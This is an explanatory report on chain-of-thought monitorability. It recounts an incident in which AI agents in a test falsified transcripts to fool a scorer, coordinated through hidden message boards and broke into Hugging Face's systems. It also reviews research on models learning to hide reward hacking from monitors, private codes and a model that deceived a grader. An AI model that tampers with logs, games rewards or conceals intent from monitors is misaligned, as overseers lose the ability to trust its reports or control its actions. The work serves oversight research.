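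The investigators' early set of about 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and they couldn't tell from it how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With a nearly complete set, they could match messages to the agents that wrote them and follow projects from one agent to the next. They also discovered that agents had falsified some of the records.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they found ways to make transcripts show false commands or results. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such changes. A log written by separate software had seemed to be a structural aid to oversight, but it is one only if the agent can't interfere with that software. The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, where they often discussed the tampering openly, and this helped investigators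 recognise that the action log was unreliable. The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones.

### Why the record didn't prevent the attack

There was far more text than people could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, 1,300 transcripts would contain 2.6 billion tokens, which would take one person about 65 working years to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators, who had six days on site, relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents for most of the analysis and used about $400,000 of computing credits.

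These AI agents overlooked data, reported nonexistent differences between datasets and often accepted the attackers' view of events. An early search for deception also missed the falsified records. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't be sure that it hadn't misled them. Fortune (2026) argues that these problems cast doubt on OpenAI's plan to have AI models monitor other models' chains of thought. The concern is reasonable, but a monitor's task is easier in one respect. It only has to notice that an agent is breaking into another company's systems, while the investigators had to explain what hundreds of agents did over several days.

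OpenAI staff had seen readable evidence before the attack. According to the company's technical report, an internal team observed activity on an earlier message board around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents using the software store as a message board, but the responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, after an outage, and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later, before the leaders responsible for incident response had recognised the significance of the messages. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity only on 19 July.

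OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which erased the old messages. This did not remove the models' ability to build message boards, and agents had created new ones by 8 July. OpenAI notes that its internal research model had trained while earlier boards existed, so the habit may have survived in its weights. But the agent that started the main new board didn't know about the one other agents had begun hours earlier, and its reasoning shows it working out the idea by experiment.

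The test environment lacked safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. The company says its current chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Nobody can rerun the incident to check this. If OpenAI is right, the written reasoning contained enough warning to prevent the attack, provided someone acted on the alert. In June, responders had not acted on an alert.

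## Training methods that change what the written reasoning reveals

The agents that attacked Hugging Face often discussed their tampering openly in their chains of thought. Whether future agents do the same depends partly on training, which can change what a model writes down even if its architecture stays the same.

In reinforcement learning, each of a model's attempts at a problem earns a reward, R. A simple method compares R with the group's average reward, R̄, and changes the weights in the direction

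(R − R̄) × Σ ∇ log π(token)

Here π(token) is the probability the model gave to a token it wrote, and ∇ log π(token) is the change in the model's weights that would make that token more likely. The sum covers every token in the attempt, including the reasoning. Suppose one attempt in four is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so training makes every token in the correct attempt more likely, with a multiplier of 0.75, and every token in the others less likely, with a multiplier of 0.25. Rewarding the answer therefore also changes the reasoning, even if nobody reads it.

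### Rewarding only the result

When the reward depends only on the answer, training strengthens whatever reasoning tends to come before a rewarded answer. If a model writes "the tests check only three inputs" and then passes the tests with a program that handles only those three, training makes both the shortcut and the written reasoning behind it more likely, without giving the model an incentive to hide that reasoning.

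In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, researchers at Harvard measured the effect on two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the models for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and formatting. The table gives the average gain in g-mean² (a monitor's true positive rate times its true negative rate). The early gain is the largest improvement in the first 300 steps, and the late gain is measured from that peak.

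| Training data | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, code, science and instruction following | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| The same without instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the best of several noisy scores usually beats the starting score even if nothing has changed. The gains also depended heavily on the training data. Training on science made the larger model considerably less monitorable on coding and sandbagging tests. Training on instruction following, which rewards a model for meeting explicit constraints, helped most consistently. Models that trained on the other subjects for 600 steps and then on instruction following for another 600 reached peak scores of 0.639 and 0.566. Models that skipped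 instruction following reached 0.542 and 0.420, though they also trained for fewer steps.

Hard problems and long responses reduced the benefit. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after training on easy maths problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones, below the 0.25 a monitor would get by guessing. Raising the maximum length of training responses from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average from 0.36 to 0.29, although the model became slightly better at its tasks. Frontier developers want models that solve hard problems with long reasoning, so their training may resemble the conditions in which monitorability improved least.

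The cause of the gains also makes them less reassuring. Monitorability tended to rise as the models' responses became less varied and as the models attended more to the prompt when writing their reasoning and answers. But it tended to be lower when they attended more to the reasoning when writing their answers. The tests put a hint in the prompt, so a model might score well by discussing the prompt closely in reasoning that had little influence on its answer. To test for this, the researchers altered the conclusion of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. The results mostly agreed with g-mean² for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

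Rewarding only results can change a model's values. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) notes that this training can lead models to exploit a flawed reward instead of doing the intended task. That raises p, the chance of misconduct, though the model may still describe the exploit plainly in its reasoning.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks good to a monitor

A developer who reads about such a trick may want to penalise the model for planning it. The reward then becomes

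R = T − λM

where T is 1 if the program passes its tests, M is 1 if a monitor flags the reasoning, and λ is the size of the penalty. The reasoning tokens now affect the reward directly, as well as through the answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that honest attempts pass 30% of the time, cheating always passes, and λ is 0.8. An honest attempt earns 0.3 on average. Cheating earns 0.2 if the model announces it and 1 if it doesn't. Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating would earn 1, so the penalty creates an incentive to stop announcing it. If the monitor also checked the model's actions and caught 90% of silent cheating, silent cheating would earn only 0.28 on average, slightly less than honesty. Whether the model learns to stop cheating or to hide it therefore depends on whether the monitor can detect cheating that the model doesn't announce.

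Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI gave early evidence of the problem in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, penalising reward hacking in the chain of thought taught models to conceal their intent while they continued to hack. In that case, d, the chance that overseers catch misconduct, falls while p stays high. The monitor also raises fewer alarms, so the developer could wrongly conclude that p has fallen.

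The later paper *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) confirms that deliberately training against a monitor can make a model's reasoning less monitorable, though further training improved the test model's monitorability again. The evidence on weaker, accidental pressure is more reassuring. OpenAI accidentally graded the chains of thought of some of its models, investigated, and concluded that this had probably not had substantial effects. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, one reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern they would otherwise have had. Accidental grading may also do less damage than training against a monitor because the grader isn't necessarily looking for admissions of misconduct.

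Anthropic has also accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought, and has done so several times. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* attributes this partly to priorities, since Anthropic's risk report relied little on monitoring chains of thought. OpenAI, which does rely on such monitoring, has committed to not putting direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models. Its own accident shows that a developer needs to check its reward code as well as adopt a policy.

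Penalising suspicious reasoning is hard to call value-neutral. A tendency to admit or conceal mistakes is a disposition, so if a model learns to hide its cheating, its values have changed and it has also become harder to oversee. But the model may have learned only to avoid certain phrases, without aiming to mislead anyone, and a reader can't tell which happened from one transcript. Testing whether the model also conceals the cheating when asked about it directly, or on tasks where it was never penalised this way, would give better evidence.

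OpenAI describes a similar difficulty with metagaming, a model's reasoning about how people will grade or monitor it. Researchers may be unable to tell whether the model cares about grading and monitoring for their own sake or only as a means to something else.

### Rewarding brevity

Long reasoning costs money, so developers also reward models for keeping it short. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

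- A hard limit cuts off every response at a fixed length, so a model earns nothing if it hasn't reached the right answer by then. Responses that are already short face no further pressure.
- A target length appears in the prompt, and the model loses reward for missing it in either direction. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, or 0 for a wrong one, minus α|b − n|, where b is the target, n is the actual length and α sets the strength of the penalty.
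- A relative reward compares the lengths of several responses to the same problem. If three correct responses have 400, 600 and 800 tokens, their length scores are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. With a weight of 0.2 on length, their rewards are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9.

None of these rewards depends on the content of the reasoning. But a model that has to shorten its reasoning can cut any mention that a user's opinion influenced it without making its answer less correct. Brevity can therefore remove useful evidence even though nobody has penalised the model for providing it.

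In practice, the shortened reasoning kept much of the evidence. When information about a user's views swayed the models' decisions, monitorability never fell by more than 0.08 on the g-mean² scale, although some chains of thought were up to 70% shorter. Even very short ones usually began by summarising the user's views. Monitorability fell further on medical questions where the prompt presented a wrong answer as the usual diagnosis or the view of most colleagues. With a target of 512 tokens, scores on these questions fell by more than 0.2 in all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 in one. Some of the shortened reasoning no longer mentioned the misleading remark. In other cases, the model mentioned it only as support for a conclusion it seemed to have reached on medical grounds.

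Other studies of length penalties have had mixed results. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite one by MacDermott and colleagues that found no consistent effect on monitorability, and one by Kaufmann and colleagues that found that the penalties reduced it in toy tasks.

Brevity did more damage to faithfulness, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured by asking whether the reasoning helped another model predict answers to related questions. If a is the accuracy of those predictions, the score is

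(a with reasoning − a without) / (1 − a without)

If the reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Scores fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models had become less consistent. One model had predicted diabetes almost entirely from patients' glucose levels and had named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training, it still called glucose the main risk factor, but its predictions no longer reliably followed glucose levels, so a monitor could understand the explanation and still be wrong about what the model would do next. The model's score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

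Of these training pressures, brevity is probably the closest to value-neutral. The trained models were no more likely than the originals to tell users what they wanted to hear, so where monitorability fell, it was mainly because the models disclosed less about what influenced them. Their answers did become less consistent, which is a change in behavior, though not obviously a morally worse one.

### Training on text that other models wrote

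Developers can also train a model to imitate reasoning that another model wrote, usually without a reward. The model learns to predict each token of the transcript, so the training applies to the reasoning as directly as to the answer. If the other model leaves out steps or avoids certain admissions, the new one learns to do the same.

Selecting the training transcripts can have an effect similar to a penalty. Suppose an older model produces 1,000 transcripts, cheats in 50 of them, and admits it in 30 of those 50. A developer removes the 30 and trains a new model on the other 970. If the new model copies them exactly, it cheats 2.1% of the time (20 in 970) instead of 5%, but never admits to cheating. A monitor that relies on admissions would miss 20 cases per 1,000 transcripts from the old model and about 21 from the new one. The developer has more than halved p, but the risk of uncaught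 cheating, p(1 − d), hasn't fallen.

The invented example shows why this kind of training is hard to classify. The new model behaves better on average, but its reasoning reveals less about its remaining misconduct.

A small amount of training on edited reasoning can also give a model more control over its written reasoning. In a research note, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) edited reasoning from four open models so that it followed an instruction, such as to use only capital letters. After the models trained on 240 of these examples, their average controllability on a separate set of tests rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Because so little training was enough, Nishimura-Gasparian suspects that it brought out an ability the models already had. The note doesn't show that the models became harder to monitor.

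Training data that describes monitoring might also affect how much a model's written reasoning reveals. The post *astra is hard to monitor* points out that training data may now include many accounts of AI companies reading chains of thought, and suggests that OpenAI should have considered this when explaining Astra's lower monitorability. Nobody has yet shown that these accounts contributed to it.

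### Why findings on controllability differ

Nishimura-Gasparian's experiment used CoT-Control, a test suite that OpenAI and university researchers released in March 2026. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an established benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning. The problems cover science, general knowledge, programming and the use of software tools. Shivam lists the 13 models in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*: five from OpenAI (including GPT-5.2), three versions of Claude and five open models.

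OpenAI reports scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a higher maximum, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI may have left that model out of its range because it was no longer current. The Decoder also reports that models followed instructions about their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. They generally understood the instructions about their reasoning and often noticed that they were breaking them, but continued anyway. Telling them that someone was monitoring the reasoning raised their scores by at most four percentage points.

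OLMo-3-7B, the small model whose score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, was training on maths. But Pachocki and colleagues found in November 2026 that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. These findings are compatible, because the later one doesn't claim that every kind of reinforcement learning increases controllability, but developers need to know which kinds do.

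Length may explain part of the difference. A model fails a CoT-Control task if it breaks the instruction anywhere, and training on maths often makes reasoning longer. If each sentence has an independent 98% chance of complying, a model succeeds 36% of the time over 50 sentences but only 1.8% over 200, even though its control over each sentence is the same. GPT-5.2 scored 15.4% on the original tests, but The Decoder reports a score of 0.2% when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. Newer models can still gain control at a fixed length. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra's 60.9% was for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, and that GPT-5.5 Thinking scored only 1.7% at that length.

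The kind of reward probably matters too. Training that only checks answers to maths problems doesn't reward a model for obeying instructions about its wording. Commercial models also learn to follow detailed instructions, and may learn from transcripts in which other models did so. That skill could spread from their answers to their reasoning, and Nishimura-Gasparian's results suggest that this would take little training. Researchers could test this explanation by continuing to train two copies of one model, one on maths alone and the other on maths and instruction following, then comparing their controllability at equal reasoning lengths.

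If the explanation is right, the same training could make a model more open by default and better at hiding things on request. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, where the models had no reason to conceal anything, instruction-following data produced some of the largest gains. Better control over reasoning would then reduce d mainly for models that would use that control against their overseers. Even for those models, the link is uncertain. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's November study found that, in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor.

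## Changes that make models easier to oversee

Overseers can read models' written reasoning because of two changes that developers adopted to make models more capable. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solve more hard problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. Their main concern was performance, but they noticed that the steps also gave people some view of the model's behaviour. They warned that nobody could yet fully describe the computation behind an answer. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

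Before models wrote out their reasoning, a model that got a maths problem wrong usually left no working to check. Monitors that can read a model's reasoning do better in practical settings than monitors that see only its actions, according to *Monitoring Monitorability*.

AI agents gave overseers more to read, because other software can log the commands they send. Developers connected models to other software through text because language models already produce it and most programs already accept typed commands. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes monitoring of actions as easy and already in use, though this monitoring misses a model's intentions until the model acts on them. The log matters most when a model writes out no reasoning. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls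 and no chain of thought.

### How much of this was luck

The forum post *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* calls readable reasoning a "happy accident". It results from transformers' limited depth, their training on human text and rewards that don't depend on the reasoning, though nobody chose it for the sake of oversight. OpenAI says that reinforcement learning in effect searches for chains of thought that help the model reach a rewarded answer, so the text tends to be useful as well as candid.

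By luck, the most efficient route to more capable models also led them to reason in readable text. Transformers replaced LSTMs largely because they train efficiently in parallel, and the need to write out long reasoning was a side effect. If recurrent networks had trained as efficiently, developers might have obtained long reasoning without any text. Even now, the reasoning is not always readable. According to the same forum post, GPT-5 has produced gibberish in its chain of thought.

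### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Training that rewards only results sometimes makes a model's written reasoning easier to monitor, though *Monitorability as a Free Gift* finds that this effect depends strongly on the data. Developers can also train for it directly, as Bakker and Anwar do by adding a separate training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output.

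Their objective is the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output. It measures how much reading Z reduces uncertainty about O for someone who has already read X. To estimate it, the researchers sample n chains of thought and outputs for one prompt, then calculate how probable each output would be after each of the n chains. The reward for pair i is

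rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens and π is the probability the model gives it. Suppose there are four chains of thought, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain but 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer had a probability of 0.8 after all four, the reward would be zero, because a reader would learn nothing from knowing which chain the model wrote.

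The calculation needs no labelled misconduct and no monitor. An overseer usually cares about one property of the output, Y, such as whether a program cheats. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which introduced the objective, relates the two quantities:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The overseer wants the information measured by the first term on the right. Training could raise the total through the second term alone, for example by making the reasoning more informative about variable names. If training only adds information about the output, the first term can't fall for any property, but training might also remove some information. In the paper's experiments, monitors were generally more accurate when mutual information was higher.

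A model could also earn the reward with a private code, such as opening with "First" whenever it is about to cheat. Bakker and Anwar therefore penalise changes to the outputs that follow a given chain of thought, which discourages the model from giving old words new meanings. They also cap the reward for the most informative chains in each group, so that training concentrates on the rest.

The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative. One was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that they had trained to reason more briefly. Its score for coverage and legibility on hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in reasoning length. On two other benchmarks, it recovered 42% and 24%. The abstract claims that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability,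 but these figures don't support that.

The other two models had learned to hide misconduct. A small coding model had been trained to pass visible tests while evading a monitor. A customer-support model had been trained on synthetic documents that taught it to conceal product defects and described a monitor that could lead to its shutdown. The model's reasoning became harder to read even though those documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning. Descriptions of monitoring in training data can therefore cause concealment, at least in a constructed case. The table shows both models before and after the new training. The last column is the misconduct rate multiplied by the share of misconduct that the monitor missed.

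| Model | Misconduct | Share of misconduct caught | Uncaught misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model that cheats on tests | 86.3% → 26.6% | 1.4% → 37.4% | 85% → 17% |
| Support model that denies defects | 55.6% → 24.5% | 39.5% → 93.1% | 34% → 1.7% |

Most of the drop in uncaught cheating came from the coding model cheating less. If it had cheated as often as before, better detection alone would have reduced uncaught cheating only to 54%. When the researchers swapped chains of thought between versions of the model, they found that the trained version mainly wrote reasoning that would have led the old version to write correct code too. The method is therefore not value-neutral. It improved this model's conduct, but because it changes conduct, its effect on a model with more firmly held bad goals is hard to predict.

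For the coding model, removing the penalty on changed meanings reduced cheating further, to 10.7%, and the monitor caught 54.5% of it. But the monitor also flagged 20.1% of the programs that didn't cheat, compared with 3.9% under the full method, and only 20.7% of programs passed hidden tests, compared with 48.6%.

For models with undamaged reasoning, the training also made monitors and probes 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting unsafe answers on three safety benchmarks. However, it roughly doubled the length of the reasoning on a set of ethical questions. Bakker and Anwar have not shown that the gains last through later training or appear in stronger agents whose faults arose naturally.

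The method also puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI has committed not to do in its frontier models. No monitor takes part, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor looks for. But Bakker and Anwar acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning. They found no meaningful increase in controllability on science questions after accounting for length.

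The formula also has a more basic limit. If a model can work out the answer silently and gives the same answer whatever it writes, every chain of thought earns zero reward. The method therefore provides the least training signal on tasks where the model already reasons without writing its reasoning down.

### Networks with few connections

Some researchers try to make the computation itself easier to follow. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others and often contributes to many unrelated concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero, by keeping only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 survives.

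The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code. For each one, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task, freezing every other part of the network at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another records whether it was single or double. When the quoted text is about to end, an attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

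Another circuit counts how deeply one list sits inside another. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model failed in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure that nobody had looked for is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description of a circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that many individual weights in sparse models can be explained on their own, which was not true of the ordinary models it tested.

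Removing weights makes models much less capable. For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Making the network larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They call the models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. People also have to do much of the interpretation, which took about one researcher-day for each of the three circuits they studied by hand.

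Sparse models may therefore be more useful for studying other models than for replacing them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small components that translate between their activations, so that people could study the sparse model instead of the original. The results of this method are preliminary, and none of the experiments tests whether a monitor catches more misconduct.

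### Separate compartments for dangerous skills

Mixture-of-experts models, which are already common, use a kind of sparsity that takes less compute. A component called a router chooses which parts of the network, called experts, process each token. The experts often specialise in surface features of text, so knowing which ones ran reveals little about what the model is doing.

Watts and Sokol proposed in November 2026 to assign roles to the experts. Nobody has built or tested their design. A shared "commander" would read the input and plan. A router would then send each token to a general module or to specialist modules for subjects such as virology or hacking, and a final shared module would produce the output. Within the commander, labelled experts would handle skills such as deception and long-term strategy.

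A monitor would watch the routing instead of the text. If a task drew heavily on both the hacking module and the experts for avoiding detection, the system could disable the module or alert staff. This pattern would justify a closer look but would not prove bad intent, because a security tester who has to think like an intruder could produce it too. Monitoring the routing would also be much cheaper than having a language model read every chain of thought, which Watts and Sokol put at up to 20% of the cost of running a model in some cases.

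The design works only if the skills stay in their modules. To keep them there, developers would label the training data by subject and send each example through the matching module, while freezing the others or limiting what they could learn from it. Dangerous knowledge could still leak into the shared parts of the model. A model could also combine harmless skills, such as general chemistry and planning, into a dangerous one without using any flagged module. Later reinforcement learning might move skills out of their modules, especially if developers penalised the model for triggering the monitor. Watts and Sokol warn against such penalties, for the same reason other researchers warn against penalising suspicious reasoning.

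They cite a related method that localises knowledge with a penalty of about 6%, and expect a similar figure for theirs, but the related method has been demonstrated only on small models. They propose experiments such as removing a module to see whether its skill disappears, and penalising its use to see whether the skill moves elsewhere. They would consider that version of the design not worth using if they couldn't tell from the routing which skills a small model was using, and removing modules didn't weaken those skills.

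### Translating activations into words

Overseers can also leave the model as it is and build better tools to read it. Probes have detected some kinds of reasoning in vectors, but they need labelled examples of what they should find. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a tool at Anthropic that needs no such labels. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study:

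1. The model reads some text, and researchers take its activation, h, at one token and one layer.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
3. The reconstructor reads only that description and produces a vector, ĥ, that should match h.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

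If the description omits something important about h, the reconstructor should do worse. The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. The finished tools scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward does not require the description to make sense to people. In early experiments, some verbalizers gradually began to produce garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers now first train both parts on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, and penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style.

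The clearest use so far is detecting when a model recognises a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. They took the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript, had the verbalizer describe them, and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. They counted more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested in its text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26% on a popular coding benchmark and 16% on a test of destructive behaviour, against less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

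Nobody can observe what the model really believed, so the researchers also checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they rewrote test questions to look more realistic, and it rose or fell when they pushed the model's activations towards or away from recognising a test. These checks support comparisons between evaluations but not the exact rates. For instance, if the grader would respond to 1 token in 200, the transcript would be counted 22% of the time with a sample of 50 tokens. The method can also miss recognition that the model states openly. In a blackmail scenario, it gave a lower rate than the written reasoning did, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of a long response.

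The tool has also exposed an attempt to deceive a grader. Although told not to use macros, Claude Mythos Preview used one and added a variable to its code stating that it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the verbalizer described the variable as a "compliance marker to signal to potential checkers", according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*.

Anthropic also had AI agents audit a model that it had trained to have a hidden motive. Without seeing the training data, agents with the autoencoder identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents with other tools did so in less than 3%. This is a large relative improvement, but agents with the autoencoder still failed at least 85% of the time.

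### When the description is wrong

Autoencoders often invent details. According to The Decoder, their claims about general topics were accurate about 64% of the time, but their specific quotations or numbers were accurate only 24% of the time. These figures cover claims about the text the model had read, which people can check. The error rate for claims about the model's reasoning is unknown because people can't check those in the same way. More training didn't make false claims less common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes that recur across several tokens and confirming them by other methods.

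One difficulty is that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better than the descriptions at classifying what the activations contained. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same objection in its title.

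The verbalizer and reconstructor can even develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer might write "the text mentions a king" whenever the user is angry, and the reconstructor might learn to read that as anger. The pair would then score well even though the description was false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs trained together consistently developed such codes in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the true content, and two natural remedies failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in their own tools. When they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. That makes a code based on exact wording unlikely, but a false statement keeps its meaning when it is paraphrased or translated, so the reconstructor might still recognise it.

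A verbalizer might also draw its own conclusions from an activation and attribute them to the model. A stricter evaluation would test the verbalizer on things the model can't or won't report. For example, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages and asks the model for the writer's native language in 32 ways to check whether any of them elicits the correct answer.

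The computation required limits how much of a transcript an overseer can examine. At 500 tokens for each activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical, which would rule out many from the Hugging Face attack. Each autoencoder also reads only one layer. In the audit, one trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the hidden motive, but others trained on layers two thirds of the way through did not.

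The published tests all involve models that reason in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report none on continuous-thought or looped models, where the tool might be needed most. The method could in principle read any vector, but the preliminary training would have to change because it relies on summaries of the text before an activation. A summary of the question wouldn't include what the model had worked out in six later vectors. Some information may also not translate naturally into words. A good first test would use the small vector-reasoning models that solve arithmetic problems, because researchers already know which intermediate results some of these models' vectors contain.

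### What each gain depends on

OpenAI treats monitorability as central to its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Pachocki and colleagues note that monitorability could come from actions or activations as well as written reasoning. The table compares the options. Its last column assumes that a developer moves most long reasoning from text into vectors. That column is partly a judgement, because few of these methods have been tested under that condition.

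| Gain | What it rests on | Main cost | If reasoning moves into vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Limited depth, human training text and ungraded reasoning | Little at first, since it also adds capability | Mostly lost |
| Logged commands | Software that agents can't alter | Storage and review | Survives, but without the reasons for actions |
| Mutual-information training | Text that still affects the output | An extra training stage and often longer reasoning | Applies only to what the model still writes |
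| Sparse weights | Few connections per neuron | Too much capability for frontier use | Could survive in a new sparse model |
| Compartments (untested) | Skills that stay in labelled modules | Perhaps a few per cent, plus labelling | Could survive, because the monitor reads routing |
| Natural language autoencoders | Activations that words can describe | Heavy computation and frequent errors | Unknown, and would need retraining |

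Logged commands are the only entry that is both widely used and likely to survive the change, but they show what a model did, not why. Compartments might preserve a little of that missing information, but a developer would probably have to adopt them before training began. Overseers can train an autoencoder after the model exists, provided that the developer gives them access to the model's activations and enough time to train and check the autoencoder before release.

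## The case of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to trace a loss of oversight in a commercial model to one algorithmic change. OpenAI changed many things at once and has published few details of the design.

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. An unnamed source identified the technique as recurrent depth, or looping. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI promised in a blog post the same day that Astra would come with additional chain-of-thought monitoring.

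Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. According to *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, didn't know whether Astra's reasoning would be much harder to monitor, but worried that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence enormously.

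### What OpenAI confirmed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim infers that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, because GPT-4 couldn't do much in one step.

The statement is consistent with more than one design. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 had 100 layers. Astra's depth could then be anything from 50 to 200 layers, and a depth of 200 could come from either a 50-layer model that runs its layers four times or an ordinary 200-layer model. The statement also doesn't cover how Astra stores its KV cache, which can lengthen a looped model's hidden chain from one token to the next. It also doesn't rule out that Astra does far more in one pass than GPT-4 did at the same depth.

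| Claim about Astra | Who made it |
|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | An unnamed source; Pachocki didn't deny it |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible | OpenAI researchers, as Kahn paraphrases them |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, on the record |
| It runs its loop three or four times | An outside guess based on Pachocki's statement |

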